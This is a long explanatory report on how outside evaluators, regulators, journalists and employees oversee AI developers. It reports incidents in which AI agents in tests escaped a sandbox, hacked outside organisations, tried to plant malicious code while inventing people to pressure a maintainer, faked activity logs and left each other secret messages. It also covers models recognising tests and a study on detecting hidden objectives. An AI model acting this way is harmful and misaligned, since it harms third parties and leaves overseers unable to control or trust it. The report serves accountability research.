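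Apollo Research, in London, tests whether models deceive the people who use or train them. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models under voluntary agreements. Gray Swan, an American security company, runs contests that award prizes for breaking models' safeguards. AVERI, an institute that the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, works on how AI developers should be audited but leaves the auditing to others. Two scorecards, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index and Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, grade developers mainly on what they publish.

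| Evaluator | Who funds it | What developers contribute | What it sees, and for how long | Who can limit publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors, including AISI, and a small EU contract | Free tokens | Anything from a single report to eleven weeks of internal data | The developer can cut private facts, and has sometimes held a veto |
| Apollo Research | Grants and commercial work | Early access, and fees for some work | Unreleased models, often for days or a few weeks | Private contracts decide; results often appear in the developer's own reports |
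| AISI | British government | Free access, sometimes with safeguards off | Released and unreleased models, for as long as the developer agrees | AISI, within its agreements with developers |
| CAISI | US government | Free access | Released and unreleased models, for as long as the developer agrees | The US government, within its agreements with developers |
| Gray Swan | Investors and clients | Fees, prize money and access | Contest entries and clients' products, for the length of the job | The client, for private work |
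| AVERI | Donors | Nothing | No models | AVERI |
| AI Safety Index | Donors to the Future of Life Institute | Answers to a questionnaire | Public documents and those answers, up to a cut-off date | The institute |
| Transparency Index | Stanford and its funders | Information and corrections | Public documents, once per edition | The researchers |

Most of the contracts behind this table are secret, so the last column partly describes what evaluators usually do.

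A short visit can be enough when the task is clear. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October METR described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which one of its employees carried out with someone from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Such exercises can prove that a weakness exists with a single successful attack, but they can't prove that a model is safe, however many attacks fail.

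The kind of access evaluators get matters as much as the time they have. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) by training a model to pursue a secret aim and asking four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to the model did not. Four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate, but most outside evaluators have had roughly the same access as the team that failed.

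A model can also detect that it is being tested. Apollo received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, days before the release. The model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo gave no formal assessment. Apollo doubted the results would mean much without many more experiments.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay an inspector comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Factories there with a high potential to pollute must hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the regulator and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

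The trial covered 473 factories over two years. A lottery put 233 of them under new rules, and the rest kept the old system. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool. They also sent engineers to repeat a random fifth of the measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but 59% actually did, so the auditors caught at most about one offender in eight. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people.

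Emissions fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest factories. Because a lottery decided which factories came under the new rules, this is stronger evidence than the research on credit raters, who chose whom to cover. The main limitation is that the rules were introduced together, so nobody can tell how much the common pool would have achieved without the spot checks.

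### What would work for AI models

Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure dust and had a legal limit to compare it with, but they wrote down false numbers because they would have lost clients by reporting the truth. An honest evaluator of AI models may still have no reliable way to measure the danger. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, pointed out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that developers may have trained their models to do well on the available tests. Changing who pays evaluators would free them to report what they find, but it would not give them better ways to measure risk.

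Spot checks are the easiest part to adopt. A second team could repeat a random fifth of an evaluator's tests on a saved copy of the same model. This would expose careless or slanted work, but not a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, because it would behave well for both teams.

Random assignment is harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of factories and many auditors, because there are perhaps half a dozen leading AI developers and very few evaluators with the right skills. A common pool of funding seems more practical, and METR's income from many donors already resembles one. But the Gujarat regulator could also close a factory, so owners had a reason to fear an honest report. An AI developer that gets a bad evaluation usually risks only embarrassment, unless a law attaches some consequence to it.

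### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

METR also saw a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

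The public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, and a lawyer who compared it with the records would have approved it. Only someone who had read both versions could tell how much uncertainty Anthropic had left out.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed its early-warning threshold by then. Five days after the review, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

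METR (2026) had also criticised the previous edition, from February. It found in May that the report's evidence did not support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because it had other evidence that the model couldn't do such research by itself.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day as the review, was the larger piece of work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on it between 12 August and 29 October. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal figures on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no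 payment. It neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it reviewed Anthropic's records, much as a financial auditor would.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported the main finding the same day. The published part of the evidence is a composite of many benchmark scores. This composite had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

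| Way of calculating the benchmark trend | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR thought most of the alternatives behind the 1.1-to-2.9 range fitted the data about equally well. Someone who relied only on this data could therefore reasonably believe that Anthropic had barely sped up or that it had nearly tripled its pace. METR's narrower judgement rested partly on evidence that the public couldn't see.

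METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October, though Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the share. In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight. The discussion of a personal estimate by Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, suggests how such a large gain for individuals could fit with a much smaller one for the company. Work that AI can't speed up becomes a bottleneck:

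overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of work AI can't speed up + share it can ÷ speed-up on that share)

If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged (a hypothetical split), research overall would be 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.85 times as fast.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

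Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted information could show other developers how to move faster.

That explanation is believable, because a method that doubles the pace of research would be valuable to any competitor. Anthropic also let METR publish the unflattering conclusion that its August report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic was selling shares to the public at the time, which gave it other reasons to be careful, and outsiders can't check whether it removed more than it needed to. A reviewer whom Anthropic hadn't chosen could read the full version and say publicly whether each cut was necessary.

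METR's other recent work shows that the amount of text cut from a report is a poor measure of the evaluator's independence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not xAI. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* (2026), each company could decide which of its private evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under much stricter terms, which dated from before METR's team moved into Anthropic.

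| METR's work | What METR saw | The developer's power over publication | What the developer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on four companies, spring 2026 | Internal models, their written reasoning and other private evidence | Could withhold private evidence | Nothing else that mattered, except where the report noted it |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto the review or cut any part | Nothing |
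| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Could cut private facts | Most of the most informative evidence |

Anthropic redacted nothing when it had a veto and METR had seen only one document, but it redacted a great deal when METR had better terms and had seen far more material worth keeping secret. A review without redactions may therefore mean that the evaluators saw nothing sensitive.

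### The attack that began inside a test

AISI discovered harmful conduct during one of its own tests in July 2026. It had asked AI agents to solve a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access and with the developers' filters against hacking switched off. Over several days, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it.

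The maintainer caught the code and refused it. A member of the public was also suspicious and opened it in a secure environment built for such code. AISI found out on 28 July, when its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped the tests within an hour, but the activity had begun on 25 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that staff caught it through general monitoring, because nobody had set up a system to watch the agents as they worked. If the agent had not used Tor, the activity might have continued for longer. AISI has since been searching its earlier tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

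AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted the code, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. AISI then published an account that included its own mistakes, such as setting up some tasks so that the agent believed it could not solve them within the rules. The incident was in the press by 6 August, nine days after AISI's alert (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*). By comparison, METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared twelve weeks after the risk report it criticised. AISI could move faster because the evidence was on its own computers.

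AISI said the developers cooperated with the investigation. In October Anthropic published its own assessment of the incident, which called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". That is unusually blunt for a company about to sell shares, though AISI had already made the facts public. A further AISI investigation, published on 23 October, found that newer Claude models attacked less often in a replay of the test but were more likely to remark that they were being tested, so they may have become safer or better at recognising a test.

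AISI plans to have METR review the incident independently. METR lists AISI among its funders and partners, so it is rather like an auditor paid by the client it audits. This doesn't disqualify METR. But its policy is to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove, so its review should state how much funding AISI has given it.

### What the scorecards could have known

Someone grading Anthropic from its public documents in August would have read that its research was significantly faster but not twice as fast, and could not have known how uncertain Anthropic was in private. A careful reader could have partly inferred this, since Kwa based his estimate on figures Anthropic had published, but he noted that others at METR disagreed with him.

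The scorecard graders would have missed the AISI incident until AISI published it. They could not have learned of the risk from any document, because apparently neither AISI nor the developers had expected an agent to behave like this. The graders could have checked only whether the developers had a procedure for reporting incidents.

Public documents sometimes contain bad news. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) points out that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, which the company had not noticed earlier. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised by how much alarming information Anthropic had volunteered, assuming the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Graders can't test that assumption. Developers may even score worse for being open, because reporting a failure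 gives graders something specific to mark down, while a developer that doesn't report it loses points only for lack of disclosure.

Scorecards are most useful for comparing what companies are willing to publish. In the December 2025 AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade of the eight companies, a C+, while xAI and Meta received Ds. The average score in that month's Transparency Index was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, partly because of new and stricter questions. xAI scored 14, which means that outsiders have less information about its models, but doesn't show that those models are more dangerous than anyone else's.

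### Evaluators with desks inside the company

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and a place to work. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require them to remove some sensitive facts. The acceleration assessment three weeks later showed how broad that exception can be.

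Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to employees directly. If they attend the meeting where staff decide to skip a test, they learn something that an evaluator who sees only the finished model can't discover.

Critics worry that such evaluators will come to see things the company's way, because they eat lunch with the people they judge and need the company's goodwill to return. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported widespread questions about the science of evaluation and the independence of evaluators. METR's ban on company money addresses only part of the concern. METR can operate without Anthropic's money, but it couldn't have carried out the November assessment without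 Anthropic's data, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

METR's record is some defence. In May it said publicly that the February report's evidence was inadequate, and in August Anthropic gave it much deeper access anyway. In November, after using that access, METR said publicly that the August report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic may have tolerated the May criticism because METR also agreed that the risk was very low. A stronger test will come when Anthropic wants to release a model that METR has concluded is too dangerous.

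Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator, is a more troubling case. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly and that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. If Accenture's evaluators reported a serious fault in Claude, they would be criticising a product their own firm relies on.

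Anthropic said in the same announcement that money from a common pool or the government would be better, but that neither existed yet. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out what evaluators need, including independence, which means they should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A small share of revenue does not guarantee that independence. Accenture's revenue is around $70 billion, so $200 million a year would be a tiny part of it, but Enron's fees were also well under 1% of Arthur Andersen's revenue, and Andersen's audits still failed. The Houston partners who handled the Enron account depended on it far more than the firm did. The equivalent question for Accenture is how much Faculty, the AI business that will lead the evaluations, depends on Anthropic.

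Secrecy also weakens evaluators. METR (2026) limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename, so most of METR's own experts can't check their colleagues' work. Developers have good reason to insist on these limits, since METR had two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. But evaluation methods are so unsettled that a verdict is much less useful without the evidence behind it. Cotra proposes publishing more of that evidence so that people with different views can judge it for themselves.

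### Questions to ask of an evaluation report

- What did the evaluators examine? "Tested the model" can mean three days with an early version or eleven weeks with internal records, and a report on records can't show how the model itself behaves. Check which version they saw and whether its safeguards were on.

- What did they ask for and not get? A report that lists refused requests is more useful than one that thanks the developer for its cooperation. If the evaluators never asked for something important, such as the unreleased models in METR's November assessment, look for the reason.

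- Who could change the text, and what did they remove? The terms should distinguish between a veto, a right to cut private facts and a right to comment. The evaluators should also state which of their conclusions depend on evidence that readers can't see.

- Would they have found the problem if it had been there? The best answer comes from planting a known fault, as Marks and colleagues did, and reporting how often evaluators with the same access find it. Without such a figure, "we found no evidence of deception" could describe a safe model or a weak test.

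- Could anyone else repeat the work? Look for saved models, published test questions and a second team that got the same result.

- Who will pay these evaluators next year, and who decides whether they can come back? If the answer to both is the developer, unfavourable findings deserve more trust than favourable ones, because the evaluators had something to lose by publishing them.

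## What regulators, journalists and employees bring out

Regulators, journalists and employees can find things out without a developer's permission, which safety evaluators usually need, but each has other limits. An attack by OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026 exposed many of them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop such attacks and put the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the internet was a service for fetching software. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. The California Assembly's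 briefing paper for legislators, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and told the public on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI identified the agents as its own. A victim with weaker security might not have noticed the intrusion, and then the public would have depended on OpenAI to disclose it.

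### What developers have to report

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Fisher Phillips, another law firm, puts the Act's reporting deadline at 72 hours.

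The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets exact deadlines. Most leading developers have signed at least its safety chapter, but Meta refused.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
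| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where relevant, national regulators |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| What the public sees | Safety frameworks, a report with each new model, anonymised incident figures from 2027 | Safety frameworks, a report with each new model | Summaries of safety documents, where needed to manage the risk |
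| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more |

The American fines are tiny for the largest developers. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every twelve minutes.

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The definition covers four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring. It counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

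KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading of the exclusion is more convincing, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking rather than deception. They still thought the attack arguably fell below the law's threshold, mainly because it was hard to link to a catastrophe. On 10 August an OES official told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

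Later that month METR and Redwood Research published an investigation they had done with OpenAI's permission. They found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs is a fairly clear way of deceiving a developer. The OES may still have been right about the risk of catastrophe, but its official gave that view before this evidence was public.

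The definition is also circular, because the state needs a report to judge how serious an incident was, but the developer has to send one only if the incident was serious. The state may learn little even from a report, which in New York must contain little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

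SB 53 gives the state a second, potentially more useful source of information. Large developers must send Cal OES a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a confidential portal for these summaries, where members of the public can also report incidents. The law, as reproduced by Sidley, exempts such reports from public-records requests, so investors and journalists can't read them.

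### Filings and lawsuits so far

Outsiders don't know how many incidents developers have reported to California. The state legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. The first yearly figures are due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

The first public accusation under SB 53 came from a watchdog group, the Midas Project. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the group said OpenAI had released its model GPT-5.3 Codex without safeguards that the company's own published framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. Developers that write their own frameworks can word them vaguely enough to defend themselves against such accusations.

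California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has gone much further over the Hugging Face attack. In September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, which his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes as part of a formal investigation. He sued in November, and his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

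OpenAI limited the investigators it invited, METR and Redwood, to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. If Bonta's case goes ahead, lawyers can use subpoenas to go beyond those limits and ask what OpenAI knew in May, and some of the answers may become public.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to write new safety rules. His order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). That bill would have required yearly outside audits.

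*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to carry out SB 53, recommends ensuring that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. California is drawing on the same small pool of experts as the companies it regulates. One of the report's writers now works for the OES and another for Anthropic, and one of its advisers now works for OpenAI.

### Federal testing behind closed doors

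In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, called the result a licensing system in practice. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

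The federal government can therefore examine an unreleased model and keep it off the market, which no other outside monitor can do. But if its testers find a fault and the developer fixes it quietly, a rival whose model has the same fault won't learn about it. When a release goes ahead, outsiders can't tell whether the testers were satisfied or never looked. Officials have good reason to keep details of dangerous abilities secret, but they seem to have less reason to withhold which models they tested and for how long.

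### What publicity adds to inspection

Workplace safety offers good evidence of what a regulator loses by keeping its findings secret. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can inspect less than 1% of American workplaces in a year. In May 2009 it adopted a rule that, in most regions, it would send a press release to local newspapers and the trade press whenever an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000.

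Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used that cutoff as a natural experiment. A factory with $41,000 in fines was probably about as dangerous as one with $39,000, but OSHA issued a press release only about the first. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so employers couldn't aim to stay just below it. Johnson then looked at nearby workplaces in the same industry.

An OSHA press release led to 73% fewer violations at other workplaces within five kilometres of the one it named. The effect faded with distance but reached as far as 50 kilometres. Serious injuries also fell. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Johnson estimated 40 or more in a 2017 draft that reported the same 73% drop, so the conversion into inspections depends heavily on the method.

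Employers seem to have feared their workers' reaction, since compliance improved only where unions were strong. Some may also have feared losing customers. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy mentions a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a client a week after an OSHA press release.

AI developers have reason to fear their workers too, since a good researcher can easily move to a rival. Yet California will publish its incident figures without the companies' names, which removes most of the embarrassment. There is a case for leaving the names out, because the OES depends on developers to report their own incidents, whereas OSHA's inspectors find violations themselves. Naming every company that reported an incident would penalise openness, as the safety scorecards can. Publicity is better suited to what a regulator finds itself, or to a company that failed to report an incident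 it should have.

### When a newspaper closes

Journalists can publicise misconduct without a regulator's help. In *When the local newspaper leaves town*, Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022) studied 33 closures of American daily newspapers between 2003 and 2015, which affected 1,357 factories, shops and other facilities of listed companies in 49 counties. Using difference-in-differences, they compared the change in each facility's record, from the three years before a closure to the three years after, with the change at facilities elsewhere in the same state. After a closure, violations of federal law rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%.

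Economic decline might both close a town's newspaper and increase misconduct, so Heese and colleagues tested for this. Within the same county, misconduct rose mostly at companies that local papers had covered heavily, and the increase was concentrated in counties with only one daily paper. They found similar results for closures linked to the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising income from newspapers. Local economic decline would not easily explain all three findings.

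The direction of the effect is more reliable than the percentages. Most facilities have no violations in a given year, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added one to every figure before taking logarithms. With so many zeros, the size of the result depends partly on the units. The 1.1% increase corresponds to about one extra violation a year for every 63 affected facilities (ln 2 ÷ 0.011 ≈ 63), if those facilities would otherwise have had none. The average was 0.16 violations per facility, so the true increase may have been closer to 10%. A method better suited to zeros also found an increase. The data include only violations that regulators caught, and regulators may catch fewer when no newspaper is reporting, so the real effect could be even larger.

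### Who reports on AI developers

Dozens of reporters now cover AI companies full time, at outlets including Reuters, Bloomberg, The Information, Axios and the *New York Times*, so the closure of one outlet would matter less than it would in a county with a single paper. But only one or two reporters may have good sources inside a smaller developer.

Most of these outlets depend on subscriptions and advertising. The Information sells expensive subscriptions, largely to people in technology and finance, which encourages stories about deals and revenue. Some safety reporting is funded by donors. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for reporters in other newsrooms and publishes the newsletter Transformer. One of the center's funders is Coefficient Giving, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

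Publishers also sell their articles to developers. OpenAI has signed licensing or funding deals with the Associated Press, the *Financial Times*, Vox Media, Axios and many others. Its 2024 deal with News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. The *New York Times* is suing OpenAI over copyright but has licensed its work to Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders.

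Earlier research that Heese and colleagues cite found that local papers wrote too favourably about companies that advertised in them. A licensing deal may have a weaker effect, because a five-year contract is harder to cancel than advertising, at least until renewal approaches. Vox published damaging stories about OpenAI in May 2024, days before its parent company announced a deal with OpenAI. That is encouraging, but nobody knows how many stories editors decided not to pursue.

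| Event | When it happened | Who told the public first |
|---|---|---|
| A hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum | Early 2023 | *New York Times*, July 2024 |
| OpenAI's exit agreements threatened former staff's shares | Until 2024 | Vox, May 2024 |
| OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website | May 2026 | Reuters, September 2026 |
| OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | July 2026 | Hugging Face, within days |
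| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations | During earlier tests | Anthropic, 30 July 2026 |

Reporters revealed problems that had stayed inside OpenAI for months or years. Anthropic found its three cases when it reviewed its own tests after the Hugging Face attack, so one company's disclosure can prompt another's. These five cases are too few to rank the companies. The press has covered OpenAI more than any other developer, and some of its rivals may have had similar incidents that nobody reported.

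### Why employees keep quiet

Many of the best news stories start with employees. In Dyck and colleagues' study, employees exposed more of the frauds than any other group outside management. Employees of an AI developer use new models long before anyone else. They know which tests the company dropped and who objected to a release, and these facts may never appear in a document an outsider could request.

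Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign a secret agreement promising never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused even though he expected it to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox revealed the terms, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about them. OpenAI removed the threat to employees' shares and released former staff from that promise. In July 2024, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had also restricted criticism, and said it would not enforce those terms.

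Employees are still bound by ordinary secrecy agreements. These protect real trade secrets, but an employee may struggle to describe a dangerous result without revealing how the company trained the model.

Stock options may also discourage employees from reporting misconduct. In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting*, Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal (2016) found that companies gave ordinary employees more options while misstating their accounts. Among these companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face a whistleblower. The timing is suspicious, but the study can't prove that the options kept anyone quiet, because the companies chose how many to grant.

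Chen, Ofosu and colleagues (2025) found in *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety* that giving ordinary employees options led to fewer workplace injuries. They used an accounting rule that gave companies a reason to grant fewer options by requiring them to count options as an expense. They also tested and ruled out the explanation that employees with options had just stopped reporting safety problems.

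The two findings are consistent if owning shares makes employees more eager to prevent problems but less willing to expose them, because preventing an injury helps the share price and revealing a fraud hurts it. An engineer with a large stake in Anthropic therefore has good reason to fix a dangerous model before release, but may hesitate to tell outsiders if managers release it unfixed.

NPR's estimate of the Anthropic shares held by staff works out to about $44 million per employee, though early employees own far more than recent hires. A revelation that lowered the share price by 10% would reduce the average holding by $4.4 million. Selling shares before leaking is risky, because trading on important information that the public lacks can be a crime.

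### Protections and rewards

SB 53 forbids large developers from punishing certain employees who warn the authorities or their managers about a catastrophic risk. Late amendments narrowed who qualifies, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The special protection now covers mainly staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a danger may not qualify.

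LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points to a partial remedy. The reporting duties and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk are binding law, and California already protects employees in general when they report lawbreaking. The same engineer would therefore have stronger legal protection for reporting that the company had lied about a test than for reporting that a legally released model was dangerous. Neither protection is designed for someone who goes to a journalist.

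The European Union's general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees across the United States who report serious AI dangers as well as violations.

These laws don't pay whistleblowers, but the SEC gives them 10% to 30% of the money it collects when a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Tips about fraud against a private company's investors can also qualify, so the awards were already available before any listing. But a listed company makes many more formal statements to investors, any of which could be false. Its employees also gain whistleblower protection from dismissal under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

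Suppose an Anthropic employee proved that the prospectus misdescribed a safety test, and the SEC collected $100 million. The employee's award would be $10 million to $30 million, more than the $4.4 million that the average employee would lose if the shares fell 10%. The prospect of an award therefore encourages employees to expose false statements about safety, but they would get no award for reporting a danger that the company had honestly disclosed or never mentioned to investors.

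### Doubts about the strongest models

On 24 November 2026, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Axios published the most serious account so far of employees' worries. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said both companies have models far more powerful than those they have released, and many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. They also said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests.

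Some sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Several employees said their executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and added that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills printed, neither spokesperson denied that the models had been hard to control.

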